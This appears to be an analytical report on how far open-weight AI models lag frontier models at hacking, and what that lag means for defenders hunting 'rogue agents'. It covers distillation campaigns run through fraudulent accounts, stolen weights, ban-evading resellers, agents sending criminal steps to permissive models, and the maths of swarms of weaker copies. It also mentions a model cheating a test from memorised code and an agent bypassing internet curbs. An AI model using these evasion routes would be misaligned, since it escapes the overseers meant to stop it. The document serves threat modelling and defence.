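On Anthropic's internal exploitation benchmark, which was harder, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed at all of them. In a less formal session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. GLM-5.3 worked for a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention.

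Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, measures longer attacks with CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan an attack in several dependent stages and recover when something fails. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, and that closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one, but it solved nothing on FrontierCyber, a harder suite in which models look for new flaws in real targets. Irregular thinks unreliability over long operations now limits open-weight models more than gaps in basic security knowledge do.

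GLM-5.3 then completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it trailed the leading models. "At least once" is a generous criterion, because a model that succeeds in one of many attempts gets the same credit as one that always succeeds.

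In a separate test, Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorised the original code can find the planted flaw by comparing the two versions, so GLM-5.3 may do worse on code it has never seen. However, Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so it is unclear whether the memorised code makes the measured lead too small or too large.

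### One model, several lags

CAISI makes its own lag estimates using item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tasks on a single scale, as chess ratings do for players. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would solve it 91 per cent of the time. The method can combine many benchmarks even when not every model has been tested on all of them, but an estimate based on few tests is less certain. For example, the joint assessment used only ExploitBench to estimate Kimi K3's overall hacking ability.

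In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likened GLM-5.2's general ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. For GLM-5.3, Kumari reports that CAISI estimated a lag of about four months on its combined security benchmarks, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months on Epoch's security index. The table below lists these estimates alongside AISI's results.

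| Open-weight model | Ability compared | Estimated by | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow security tasks | AISI | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber ranges | AISI | More than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow security tasks | AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Combined security benchmarks | CAISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | General | CAISI | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | AISI | Just under 7 |
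| GLM-5.3 | Combined security benchmarks | CAISI, as Kumari reports | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Combined security benchmarks | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |

For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, the lag is two or three months longer on multi-step attacks than on narrow tasks. If that holds generally, the shorter estimates are too low for rogue agents, because running a server, earning money and avoiding removal together make up one very long task. But the evidence comes from only two models and a few ranges.

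The disagreement about GLM-5.3 is harder to explain. Kumari notes that CAISI's comparison included US models available only to vetted users. Including them should lengthen the lag if it has any effect, but CAISI's estimate is the shorter one. The two organisations probably used different tests, and they may also have counted from different dates. If CAISI counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August and Epoch from its own publication in mid-October, both estimates would place GLM-5.3 at roughly the frontier of March or April.

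### Public and private benchmarks

Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. These lags are based on the number of months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each score threshold, with thresholds usually 5 percentage points apart. Developers can more easily train on public benchmarks, on purpose or by accident, because the questions and often the answers are on the internet. They can also more easily keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known public test goes up.

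The obvious explanation is that open-weight developers concentrate more on public tests. Epoch gives this as one reason why its four months may be too low. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 partly support it:

| Benchmark | Access | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
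| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Public | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive (security) | Public | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (security) | Public | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark but 36 points behind on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

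Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 was also far behind on the two security benchmarks, which are public. Like PortBench, both were still difficult for the best models. On the mathematics test every model scores close to 100 per cent, so the test can't show a lead. Anthropic had the same problem when it published its first results for Mythos Preview, because no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure what the model could do. Easy tests make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, even if nobody has trained on the answers.

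Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. People who run private benchmarks often avoid sending their questions to the Chinese developers and use other hosting companies instead. Those companies sometimes run the model slightly wrong, which lowers its score. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. A few private benchmarks have also been partly exposed to closed developers, which would let closed models pass thresholds too early.

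The estimates also disagree about the trend. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when R1 appeared, and grew afterwards. Epoch's average rose slightly from its first estimate to its second, but Epoch had changed its method. AISI, which looks only at hacking, found that the lag had shortened. Open-weight models may have been falling behind in general while catching up in hacking, but I wouldn't put much weight on any of these trends, since a single strong release can reverse them.

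### Tests where open-weight models come out level

In November 2026, Wired reported that open-weight models were close to matching closed ones at hacking, based on research by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. Vals built two simulated corporate networks. In one, the model had to break in through a public website. In the other, which was harder, it had to take over one company's network and use it to reach another's. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only through a restricted programme, achieved about 81 per cent of the goals, while an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent at a much lower price per run.

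The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* explains that the two percentages behind the 8-point lead are averages over two tests. In the harder test, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 goals (87 per cent) and DeepSeek 21 (68 per cent). If the averages give the tests equal weight, the OpenAI model must have scored about 75 per cent in the easier one and DeepSeek about 78. So the closed model was probably a little worse at the simple break-in and 19 points better at the longer attack. These separate scores are more informative than the average, and they agree with AISI's finding that open-weight models are further behind on long attacks.

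Open-weight models came out ahead in a test by the Israeli company A Security, also in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the company generated new web applications with 14 planted flaws each, so no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent per run, and was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs. Of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, the best was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also found 86 per cent per run.

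This is some evidence against the idea that open-weight models do well only on tests they have seen, but it doesn't show that they had reached the frontier. The test had only 14 flaws, so the difference between 93 and 86 per cent is a single flaw. It also included no Anthropic models. And each model worked inside A Security's own harness, which did some of the planning that weaker models find difficult by dividing the job among four agents and giving them 100 leads to follow. But a rogue agent could use a good harness too, so the test may fairly represent what a well-equipped one could do to an ordinary website.

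### Unreleased models

Published comparisons mostly leave out unreleased models. Epoch includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and notes that leading closed developers sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves for safety or commercial reasons. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and the public frontier is six months ahead of open-weight models, the company is about nine months ahead of them. Even vetted customers may not have the newest model for long. OpenAI announced on 5 November that a stronger security model, GPT-6 Cyber, was available to selected customers, according to Mediafax.

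This correction lengthens the lead of only a few defenders. A hospital or a small hosting company can't use an unreleased model, and may not get the full ability of a released one. CAISI tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards off so that refusals would not lower the scores, but the public versions have those safeguards on. A defender whose model refuses to analyse an attack has a smaller lead than the benchmarks suggest, or perhaps no lead at all.

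### Hardware

The best open-weight model is only available to an agent that can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Engineers can shrink a model by storing each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, instead of the usual 16, usually with some loss of quality. Even then, Kimi K3 needs

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

of memory. It uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but this saves computing rather than memory, because the next token may need different ones. An Nvidia H200, one of the processors on which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes. Kimi K3 would fill ten of them before doing any work.

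Smaller models may be good enough for some attacks. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, which take up 160 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it could run on two H200s. According to Kumari, Anthropic's researchers gave the model public information about two known flaws, one in Chrome, and it combined them into a working exploit after eight hours of work, with 20 minutes of human attention.

An agent on a single consumer graphics card is much more limited. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and fewer in practice because the model also needs working memory. In the latest available estimate, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer cards match frontier performance within a year. That is their total lag behind the frontier, so it already includes the general lag of open-weight models. At 14 points a year, it corresponds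 to a capability lead of up to 14 points for frontier models, compared with the 8-point lead Epoch measured over the best open-weight models of any size.

That estimate is more than a year old and covers general performance, so an up-to-date one for security tasks would be very useful. For now, a lag of six months seems a reasonable guess for an agent with data-centre hardware, and a year for one on a single consumer card, though both figures are quite uncertain.

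### No scores for hiding or hunting

All these security tests measure attacking ability, most of them on networks that nobody is defending. AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. A model that scans every machine without trying to hide can therefore score as well as a stealthy one, although a real security team might catch it early in the attack. A Security's applications did include firewalls and limits on how often an agent could send requests, but no human defenders who would investigate an attack and follow up the next day.

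Skill at exploiting browser flaws may help a little with hiding among ordinary accounts, or with finding an agent that is hiding there. But a model six months behind on ExploitBench could be a year behind at hiding, or not behind at all.

Researchers could measure this more directly by releasing a few hundred agents into a large simulated cloud with realistic customers and having a second model hunt them for a month. They would count the agents that survive and the innocent accounts that the hunter closes, then repeat the experiment with a hunter six months newer. If about as many agents survived, the extra six months would help defenders very little, whatever the difference in benchmark scores.

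## What narrows or widens the distance

The lag of about six months between open-weight developers and the leading companies could change quickly if either group sped up or slowed down. Open-weight developers catch up by training on the outputs of stronger models, by copying the leading companies' ideas and by waiting for training to become cheaper. The leading companies extend their lead when they have data, computing power or research tools that nobody else can get. A rogue agent avoids the lag if it can steal a frontier model or pay to use one.

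### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer picks the skills it wants to copy, such as fixing bugs in large programs, and sends a stronger model (the teacher) thousands or millions of prompts that call for them. It then filters the answers. For programming tasks, it can run each answer and keep only those that pass the tests. For tasks without such tests, it can ask a model to grade the answers, then discard the worst.

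The developer then trains its own model (the student) to write the remaining answers itself. Suppose the teacher answered the prompt *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *q* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token after seeing the prompt and the answer so far. A token that the student thought 25 per cent likely adds 1.39 to the sum, and one that it thought 90 per cent likely adds only 0.11. After millions of these corrections, the student tends to take the same steps as the teacher. Transcripts of the teacher's reasoning are therefore more useful than its final answers, and some companies show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

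In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The teacher can also write the tasks or score the attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for this scoring.

In distillation, the student model learns from a sample of the teacher's behaviour, without access to its weights. A student much smaller than the teacher may learn to write answers that look right without being able to work out new ones. Distillers also need continued access to the teacher. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, doubted that distilled models' abilities would hold up as companies got better at detecting distillation.

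Distillation mostly doesn't copy the teacher's safeguards, because many of them are separate programs that check requests and answers. A student can learn to refuse dangerous requests if the training data contain refusals, but its developer can filter the refusals out. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?* found that the default behaviour of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 matched Claude's safety profile on a set of test questions, though the model did not write like Claude. Other Western frontier models also matched the profile, so the match is little evidence of where Kimi K3 learned it. In the joint British and American tests, however, Kimi K3 helped to develop exploits without objecting.

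### What Anthropic says happened

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three developers mainly wanted to copy Claude's skills in programming, tool use and acting as an agent, which a rogue agent would also need. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so they went through resellers that spread the requests over large networks of accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Developers can therefore start collecting a new model's answers almost at once, although training on them and releasing the result takes longer.

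The reported numbers then grew. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) described a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below are those totals divided by the number of days each covers.

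| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These totals overstate how much new material the developers gained. Z.ai used many of its exchanges to clean up answers it already had. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work, saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic can count requests reliably but has a harder time identifying who was behind them. Outsiders can't check its evidence, and Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns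 for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

The forwarding could also distort measurements of the gap. A tester who used DeepSeek's own service might have received some answers from Claude, which would make DeepSeek's model look closer to the frontier than it was. It is unclear whether this affected any published score. Testers who run the weights on their own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, avoid the problem.

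### The accusation against Moonshot

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Six days later, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, to develop K3, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. He also said Moonshot had acquired advanced Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklisting. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department had opened a formal investigation into chip access, but that talks about blacklisting Moonshot were preliminary.

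The government objected to covert copying, not to distillation in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It said that the United States had no evidence, that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, and that the gap between American and Chinese releases was extremely short. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited Kimi K3's own technical innovations.

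The ministry's argument about timing is somewhat persuasive. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) assumes for the sake of argument that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February. On that assumption, Fable came out 114 days later, in early June, about five weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3. That seems too short for Fable to have shaped most of the training of such a large model, but it could be enough for some fine-tuning at the end.

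The researchers complained about the lack of evidence in July, two months before Anthropic published more details. Moonshot probably did distil Claude, if Anthropic has identified the accounts correctly, but the public evidence that it distilled Fable is weak. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, but the vast majority went to Opus, an older and less capable line than Fable. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai.

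### Did distillation leave Kimi K3 weak at exploits?

Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored only 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 76 per cent for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few exploits. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so they measured abilities that a developer training on those models' answers could rarely have seen.

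The rest of Kimi K3's record fits this fairly well. Irregular found that the model kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches more reliably than earlier open-weight models did. It could have learned those skills from ordinary agent work, whereas breaking a browser's defences takes specialised knowledge.

Anthropic found in its distillation research that a student model can gain dangerous abilities, including hacking, even when the teacher model's answers contain little about the subject. This is apparently because better general reasoning helps in every subject. If so, filtering hacking answers out of Claude's output would weaken a student's exploits somewhat but not prevent them.

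According to Anthropic, while developing GLM-5.3, Z.ai first tried to distil Fable's hacking ability, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to the top model of another American company, which it thought had weaker safeguards, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced nearly as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview did.

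That is what one would expect if Kimi K3 had lacked examples of hacking. However, Z.ai built its own hacking exercises from public records of software flaws, and these may have helped just as much. A cleaner test would train two copies of a student on equal numbers of a teacher's answers, leaving out security-related answers for one copy. Until someone publishes such a test, The Decoder's explanation is plausible but unproven. Strict safeguards at one company don't help much when a distiller can go to a competitor with weaker ones.

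### Fast followers

Followers would catch up even without distillation, because they learn from each new frontier model what is possible and get hints about how to do it. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance, then others work out what it did and copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras, the latest beginning with reliable agents in late 2025. For each era, they measure how long open-weight models took to match that era's first closed model.

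In the era of reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 started 12.1 points behind OpenAI's o1-preview on a combined score, and an updated R1 closed that gap 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on the choice of tests. R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores after only 4.3 months, so catching up has not become faster on those tests. Kimi K3 beat Fable on the combined score, but Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable for their daily work. Clark suspects in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 for benchmarks and somewhat weakened its general ability by doing so, though as a co-founder of Anthropic he is not a neutral judge.

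### Cheaper training

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper as algorithms improve and each dollar buys more computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two consequences. More developers can afford any fixed level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). A large investor therefore reaches a dangerous capability first and has something considerably better by the time a smaller one reaches it.

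Suppose it costs $800 million today to train a model with some dangerous capability, and this cost halves every year. A company that can spend $800 million gets the capability now, one with $200 million gets it in two years, and one with $50 million gets it in four. In two years, the company with $800 million can train a model that would cost $3.2 billion to train today.

In this example, the largest company can always afford four times as much training as the second, so faster efficiency gains shorten the second company's lag without reducing the largest company's advantage. The second company has to wait for costs to halve twice, which takes two years if they halve every year but only one if they halve every six months. Faster efficiency gains can therefore bring a given capability to rogue agents sooner, even if defenders keep the same capability lead.

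The example assumes that everyone learns of better algorithms at the same time. If the leading companies keep their methods secret, both the lead and the lag increase until employees change jobs or competitors work out the methods themselves.

### Stolen weights

A stolen frontier model starts with no lag. If the thief can't continue its training, it would fall 8 points behind in about seven months at the frontier's recent rate of 14 index points a year. Open-weight models currently trail closed ones by roughly 8 points, so the thief could then do about as well by downloading a free open-weight model.

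The thief also needs hardware that can run the model, so the file would be more useful to a criminal group or a government with a data centre than to an agent running on hijacked television boxes.

Whoever holds a stolen model's weights can distil it, training another model to imitate it, with no provider watching. They can also see the probability the stolen model gives to every possible next token, which contains much more information than a single written answer. With enough computing power, they might transfer part of its ability to a smaller model that runs on cheaper machines. This would take time and lose some quality, but the safeguards on the developer's servers would no longer apply.

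Who benefits from a stolen model also depends on what the thief does with it. A government would have good reason to keep it to itself, but a leak on a file-sharing network would help every rogue agent with enough hardware to run it.

### Rented frontier models

A rogue agent that uses a hosted frontier model has no lag until the provider detects the misuse and cuts off its access. If the agent keeps each account for *L* days and needs *R* days to replace it, it has frontier ability for *L*/(*L* + *R*) of the time.

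Anthropic's September account gives some idea of how long misused access lasts and how long it takes to replace, although the cases involved people rather than rogue agents. One group of criminals used a stolen key to Claude for about three weeks. In a separate case, the operator of a platform for life-science researchers regained access within days of a ban. An agent that kept its access for 21 days and took three days to replace it would have a frontier model 88 per cent of the time. If the provider noticed the misuse within a day, that would fall to 25 per cent. Faster detection could therefore help defenders more than having a model several months ahead on a benchmark.

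Resellers make it harder to keep rogue agents from using frontier models. In February, Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. A rogue agent that bought access from such a network would look like any other customer, and the reseller would replace any banned accounts.

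Even so, a rented model is less useful than a private copy, because the provider can refuse individual requests. The researchers' platform worked around this by sending more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. A rogue agent could use a frontier model for ordinary work, such as running a small online business, and an open-weight model for plainly criminal steps. Its pursuers would then have a more capable model than the agent only for the criminal steps.

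### When the frontier stops

If frontier models stopped improving and open-weight models kept gaining 14 points a year, the 8-point lead that Epoch AI measured would disappear in about seven months.

This probably overestimates the followers, because part of their progress comes from imitating the frontier. At the opposite extreme, suppose that they improve only by imitation, at a rate proportional to the remaining gap *G*. To stay 8 points behind a frontier that gains 14 points a year, they must close the gap at 14/8 = 1.75 times *G* per year. If the frontier stops, the gap after *t* years is

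*G* = 8 exp(−1.75*t*).

The gap is still about 2.9 points after seven months and shrinks to one point after 14. The truth is probably between the two cases, since open-weight developers also do original research.

The reason the frontier has stopped also matters. If every developer has reached the same technical limit, followers will reach it too and stop there. But if only a few companies pause, others can overtake them. If open-weight models independently improved by 14 points a year, they would be 6 points ahead after a one-year pause, although defenders could download them too.

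The pauses of August 2026 were far too short to narrow the distance much. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Followers gain about half a point in two weeks, which is too little to measure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted external hacking evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

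In September, OpenAI announced a broader, open-ended pause, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). With some exceptions, it covered training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models. A model without tools can't search logs or close accounts, so such a pause also prevents a company's best models from hunting rogue agents.

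When a company shelves a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, it keeps the model but distillers can't query it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the general public. Holding back a model may therefore slow followers down, but it also keeps the model from most defenders.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more deliberate slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Global cooperation matters most for the lead. If the leading American companies slowed from 14 points a year to 7 while open-weight developers continued at 14, the 8-point lead would disappear in about 14 months. If everyone slowed down, the lead would last, and defenders would have more time to use the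 capabilities they already had to protect real systems.

### Why the gap could widen

The leading companies increasingly train their models in environments, which are simulated workplaces where models complete tasks and the results are checked automatically. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, says these companies pay enormous sums for new environments and datasets, which followers later buy at a steep discount. He thinks people who see distillation as the main source of Chinese progress overlook this trade. If he is right, a successful crackdown on distillation would increase the lag by less than Anthropic and the White House expect.

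Lambert also expects open models to have more trouble keeping up as the frontier moves from programming to fields such as accounting, law and healthcare. Programmers have published huge amounts of code, but much of the data in these other fields is private. Private data may also give defenders an advantage in detecting rogue agents. A cloud provider could use its private records of payments, logins and traffic to train a model to recognise suspicious accounts. Open-weight developers have no comparable data for teaching a model to avoid detection, and probably little commercial reason to try.

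Computing power may become more concentrated too. In a policy paper about the year 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they closed the loopholes in chip export controls and stopped distillation. At 14 points a year, that would put them 14 to 28 points ahead in capability. But this is a hopeful estimate by a company that wants those policies, and it covers only China. An American company that published its model's weights could still narrow the gap for rogue agents everywhere.

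AI-assisted research could widen the lead, because the company with the best model also has the best research assistant. If this raised the frontier's progress to 20 points a year while followers stayed at 14, the lead would grow from 8 points to 14 in a year. But followers have AI assistants too. Clark notes that Kimi K3 wrote a compiler for graphics processors and, in one 48-hour run, designed a chip for a very small model. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its training environments and to research model designs. If followers' assistants are only slightly worse, the gap may grow slowly or not at all.

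If followers progress mainly by imitation, faster progress at the frontier increases the capability lead without changing the lag. In the imitation model above, doubling the frontier's speed to 28 points a year doubles the lead to 16 points, but open-weight models still trail by seven months. Defenders' models would be much better than the rogue agents' models, but defenders would have no more time to prepare for any particular capability.

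Open-weight developers could also stop publishing their weights, for safety or to sell access instead. If all of them stopped, the best public model would fall another 14 points behind each year, minus any gains from users training it further. Nearly all of them would have to stop for this to happen, because an independent rogue agent needs only one good model. If a single developer stopped, the effect would depend on how good the next-best public model was. If Z.ai had not published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, rogue agents would have had to use Kimi K3, which was much worse at writing exploits.

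## Whether many weaker copies can make up for lower capability

Rogue agents with a weaker model than their pursuers use might compensate by running many copies. Military analysts have studied a similar tradeoff between quantity and quality for more than a century, and AI researchers have measured how well weak models do when they can attempt the same problem hundreds of times. Both groups found that quantity can beat quality, but only on some kinds of task.

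### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, M. Osipov in Russia and Frederick Lanchester in Britain independently wrote equations for how fast two armies destroy each other. The linear law describes a battle in which each soldier can fight only one opponent at a time, as between lines of spearmen. If each Blue soldier kills four Red soldiers on average before dying, Red needs four times as many soldiers to draw.

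The square law describes a battle in which everyone can shoot at everyone else. Let Red have *A* soldiers, each of whom puts α opponents out of action per hour, and let Blue have *B* soldiers who each put β out of action. Then

d*A*/d*t* = −β*B* and d*B*/d*t* = −α*A*.

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives α*A* d*A* = β*B* d*B*, so α*A*² − β*B*² stays the same throughout the battle. Red wins if α*A*² is larger than β*B*². Having twice the numbers therefore offsets an opponent's fourfold advantage in effectiveness.

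ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes how RAND applied the square law to aircraft. Germany's first jet fighter, the Me 262, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D, but three times as many P-51Ds would have matched it. In a modern version, 950 cheap drones beat 300 jets that are each nine times as effective. Under the square law, the drones' strength is 950² = 902,500 and the jets' is 9 × 300² = 810,000, so about 300 drones would survive.

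According to *Describing Rates of Interaction between Multiple Autonomous Entities*, Lanchester's equations are nearly useless for dispersed modern forces because they treat the soldiers on each side as identical and evenly spread over the battlefield. Copies of one AI model fit the first assumption better than soldiers do, but they are also dispersed, and a copy in one company's network usually can't reach a target in another's.

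The equations also assume that each side destroys the other, but rogue agents rarely put a defender out of action, while defenders do delete rogue agents. The linear law has a second version for armies that fire blindly into an area, where losses are proportional to both the number of shooters and the number of targets. If the targets neither shoot back nor copy themselves and the number of shooters stays fixed, this version becomes d*N*/d*t* = −λ*N*. This is the random-search formula again, in which having more targets lengthens the hunt only slightly.

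Lanchester's basic equations don't include reinforcements, but rogue agents can replace their losses. *Malware Epidemics Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model* (2018) uses Lanchester's equations only for the physical half of a conflict and models the malware as an epidemic. In an epidemic model, growth depends mainly on the rates of spread and removal, so a large starting population helps less than it would in a battle.

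Even when agents do attack, they often can't combine their strength as the square law requires. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* distinguishes battles made up of duels, where individual ability may be decisive, from battles in which several animals attack one, where group size counts disproportionately. Flooding a website with traffic is like the second kind, because every hijacked device adds to the load. But having a thousand copies look for a flaw in a login page helps only if each has at least a small chance of finding it.

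### The repeated-attempt formula

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* each time it tries, and the tries are independent. It fails one try with probability 1 − *p* and all of *k* tries with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so its chance of at least one success is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Kimi K3 completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10 per cent, it needs 9 tries to match a single try by a model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and 12 to match one that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The stronger model can also retry, and two tries at 60 per cent are about as likely to produce a success as 17 tries at 10 per cent.

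However, one success in ten tries gives only a rough estimate of the true success rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent, so Kimi K3 might need anywhere from two or three tries to several hundred.

A more general calculation uses the UK AISI and CAISI scale, on which 400 points mean tenfold odds. The table shows how many independent tries the weaker model needs to match one try by the stronger.

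| Stronger model's chance in one try | Weaker model 400 points behind | 800 points behind | 1,200 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 2 | 7 | 49 |
| 50 per cent | 8 | 70 | 694 |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 95 | 949 |

On hard tasks, every further 400 points of capability gap multiplies the number of tries needed by about ten. A population of agents could probably make ten tries at most things, but a thousand long attacks on the same network would be expensive and easy to notice. The results on "The Last Ones" correspond to a gap of about 450 to 530 points, near the end of the table that requires the fewest tries.

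The table assumes that the weaker model always has some chance. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not take full control using any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so with 20 on average. If Kimi K3's real chance was 1 per cent for each flaw, 67 tries at each would match the stronger models. If it was 0.1 per cent, 669 tries would, and if it was zero, no number would be enough. The 41 failures are consistent with all three cases. GLM-5.3 could write complete exploits a few weeks later, so a rogue agent might have gained more by waiting for a better model than by retrying with Kimi K3.

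### When the tries fail together

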